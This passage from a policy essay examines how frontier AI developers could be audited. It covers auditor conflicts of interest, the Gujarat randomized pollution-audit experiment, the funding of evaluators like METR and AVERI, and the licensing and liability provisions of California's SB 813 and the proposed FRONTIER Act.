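The White House Accord's call for outside evaluators carries no penalties. A company could let an evaluator in for a week, on the company's own terms, and claim to have honoured it. Such a voluntary promise may still be better than nothing while legislators argue. The accord may also have some indirect legal force, because American consumer law forbids companies to deceive their customers. A company that advertised its compliance while ignoring the accord would take a legal risk.

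The Federal Trade Commission already uses that law against false claims about AI. In April 2025 it announced a case against Workado, which had advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. Independent testing found the tool 53% accurate on general text, which is close to chance if half the samples come from people. According to the commission, the tool's model was trained mainly on academic writing. Workado agreed to stop making accuracy claims without reliable evidence, to keep that evidence, and to tell customers about the settlement. This kind of enforcement needs no new body and suits numerical claims. It would work less well for a claim that a model poses "low" risk, which is too vague to test in the same way. It also usually begins only after customers have relied on the claim.

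### Why a paid auditor may go easy

An auditor chosen by the company it checks can lose business by being strict. Suppose it earns $1 million a year in profit from an AI company and can expect nine more years of work if the company stays satisfied. If an honest but harsh report brings a 50% chance of dismissal, it costs the auditor $4.5 million on average. A false report could cost it a licence worth $20 million if it is caught. With a 5% chance of getting caught, the expected penalty is only $1 million, so the auditor makes more money by being lenient. If a regulator repeats enough of the work to raise that chance to 25%, the expected penalty rises to $5 million, which is slightly more than the auditor would lose by being honest.

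Few auditors make this calculation openly, and many would not lie for any amount of money. The pressure mostly affects smaller decisions, such as whether a missing log is a "material weakness" or a minor gap. Companies can also look for a lenient auditor before work starts, so careful auditors may lose business without receiving a complaint.

California's ban on fees that depend on the result stops a company from promising a bonus for a clean report, but the company can still decline to hire the same auditor the next year. The FRONTIER Act has the same ban for its annual compliance audits and leaves most of the funding rules for licensed verifiers to the Under Secretary. American company law deals with part of the problem by having a committee of independent directors choose the financial auditor. At an AI company, those directors would still choose the checker of a business whose success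 they are supposed to promote.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a more thorough remedy in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*. In the Indian state of Gujarat, highly polluting factories had to choose and pay a private auditor to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Working with the regulator, the researchers kept about half of 473 factories under this system and moved the rest, chosen at random, to a new one for two years.

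Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to factories at random, so a factory could not look for a lenient one. A central pool paid every auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover proper measurements. Soon after the audits, independent engineers repeated some of the readings at a random sample of the factories. In the second year, the researchers also paid auditors more if their readings matched the repeat checks.

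Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particulates in the air, but repeat checks found that 59% did. Many of the reported readings fell just below the legal limit, which suggests that auditors made up numbers instead of measuring. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report a factory as compliant when it was not. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so hiring better people does not fully explain the improvement.

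The factories also cut their emissions of several pollutants, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest plants. This matters more than the honesty of the reports, because it shows that factories behaved differently once they expected the regulator to learn the truth. But the experiment tested the reforms as a package, so it cannot show how much each one achieved. A government that copied only the central payment might achieve much less.

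### When only a few can audit

Gujarat had plenty of people who could measure smoke, but only a handful of organisations can assess a frontier developer, and some of them have worked for the companies or hope to. If conflicts of interest leave a company with only two qualified verifiers, assigning one at random still stops the company from choosing the more lenient one, but it can get to know both. A regulator would also hesitate to revoke either one's licence, since the other might not have the staff to take over. The FRONTIER Act would help by letting verifiers subcontract parts of their work to specialists. It would also have Congress's auditors report every year on whether there were enough verifiers and how independent they were.

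Random assignment has another drawback for AI. An engineer can measure a chimney without knowing much about the factory's history, but METR needed eleven weeks to study one question at Anthropic. Assigning a new team every six months would waste much of what the previous team had learned. It might be better for the regulator to appoint a verifier for one non-renewable term of perhaps three years. The verifier would have time to learn how the company worked and would not be trying to win a renewal.

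Central payment should carry over more easily. A pool that paid for 100 evaluators at $500,000 each a year, including their equipment, would need $50 million a year, or $10 million from each of five developers. A developer at the FRONTIER Act's upper threshold spends an average of $3.3 billion a year on AI, so $10 million would be about 0.3% of its AI budget. Contributions would have to be compulsory, as they are for the PCAOB, because companies could otherwise stop paying after a bad year.

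Repeat checks would work for some claims and not others. A second evaluator can rerun a hacking test, recount the alerts from a monitoring system, or search a sample of the same logs. But a claim that benefits outweigh catastrophic risk is a judgement, and two honest teams could reach different answers. In Gujarat, a mismatch with the repeat check was good evidence that the auditor had been careless or dishonest. For AI, it might only show that the question was hard, so paying verifiers more for agreement could lead them to guess what the second team would say. The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary order an extra assessment to "reproduce or validate" a finding, but it does not require a different verifier, and using the same one would defeat much of the purpose.

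### Who pays evaluators now

METR takes no fees from AI companies, only free model access and computing credits. It runs on donations, including $17 million raised in 2024 through the Audacious Project, a programme that brings together large donors. Because it refuses fees, it could be kept out of the FRONTIER Act's market unless it worked for companies for free or the government created a central funding pool.

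AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, also relies on donors. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, founded it to develop audit standards and does not intend it to audit companies itself. Its work produced the AI Assurance Levels. Brundage has suggested that customers, insurers and investors could insist on audits before any law requires them. Fortune reported in January 2026 that AVERI had raised $7.5 million towards a target of $13 million. Its donors included Coefficient Giving and Halcyon Futures, which fund work on AI safety, along with an insurer of AI systems and some non-executive employees of frontier AI companies.

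Another of AVERI's donors, the nonprofit Fathom, has also promoted licensed verifiers. The California Legislature's *SB 813*, an analysis for lawmakers, names Fathom as the source of the Californian bill, and Fathom publicly welcomed the FRONTIER Act. Fathom has helped to pay for standards and to promote a law that would create demand for them. This doesn't make the idea of licensed verifiers wrong, but it matters when a supporter presents the two as independent developments.

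Donations free an evaluator from relying on money from the companies it evaluates, but they can stop, and donors have interests of their own. People who fund AI safety research mostly believe that advanced AI is dangerous, so an evaluator may find it easier to raise money after an alarming report than a reassuring one. Taxes or a compulsory levy would be steadier, but politicians might cut the budget if the findings embarrassed a company they favoured.

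### The case against licensing

A long-standing worry about licensing is that the industry will capture it. AI companies would hire the verifiers, employ many of the verifiers' former staff and supply much of the expertise behind the rules. SB 813 requires California's working groups to include engineers from competing AI companies, alongside safety experts. Those engineers know where the problems are, but also which rules their employers would find expensive. If several verifiers competed for a few rich clients, each would have a reason to be slightly more lenient than its rivals.

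Fathom's reply is that competition will improve verifiers' methods while the government holds them all to one public standard and revokes the licences of those whose work fails "in the field". This is persuasive for failures that happen often. Catastrophes are rare, so a bad verifier could look good for years. Suppose its leniency raises the chance of a disaster at its client from 0.1% to 1% a year. It would still have about a 95% chance of getting through five years without one:

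0.99⁵ ≈ 0.95

The government would therefore have to judge verifiers by repeat checks and smaller incidents. The FRONTIER Act permits this, since it makes inadequate protection a ground for revoking a licence even if no disaster has followed. This approach would work only if the Under Secretary had enough skilled staff to find weaknesses before a disaster.

Critics also object to legal protection for companies that pass checks. The March 2025 version of SB 813 would have given civil immunity for harm caused by AI products that a private body had certified, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) describes another early version, under which courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified product had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. Legal protection gives companies a strong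 reason to volunteer for checks, but also to seek out the easiest certifier, and injured people bear the losses when a certifier makes a mistake.

California dropped the shield, so under the law as signed, a court may consider an audit but the audit does not settle the case. This seems a fair compromise, because a company that paid for a rigorous audit and followed its advice can still use that in its defence. But companies have less reason to volunteer for audits, and without a requirement to hire an IVO, demand may be small.

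The FRONTIER Act would protect the verifiers instead. People harmed in a catastrophe could sue a licensed verifier only for death or serious injury, and only with clear and convincing evidence that its wilful misconduct had caused the harm, so they could not sue over carelessness. The practical argument for this is that a small nonprofit could not insure itself against a disaster costing billions, and without protection the few competent organisations might stay away. But the threat of losing a licence would then be almost the only incentive for verifiers to be careful. A cap on damages, or protection that excluded gross negligence, would leave victims some recourse and still keep verifiers in business.

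Another objection is that official checklists quickly go out of date. Tests that frontier models failed in early 2026 were too easy for them by the end of the year, and a law that named tests could force companies to keep running them after they stopped being useful. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation praises the FRONTIER Act for avoiding this, because it would license verifiers to judge a company's framework without writing technical standards into the statute. The Under Secretary would review the rules for frameworks every year, and a verifier could lose its licence for using outdated methods.

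That flexibility makes the Chamber of Commerce's complaint harder to answer. If each verifier may choose its own tests, two companies can pass examinations of very different difficulty, and the public may not be able to tell which was harder. A regulator could reduce the problem by requiring a small set of common tests, replacing them often, and leaving the rest to the verifiers. Companies have also objected to the burden. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes a critic of the June draft who attacked its "aggressive auditing regime" and the data that developers would have to share. The bill addresses these objections by limiting the IVO requirement to companies that spend billions on AI and letting them impose security rules on their verifiers. The cost would be small for those companies, but having to open their records to an outsider every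 six months would be a large change, since they now decide for themselves whom to invite.
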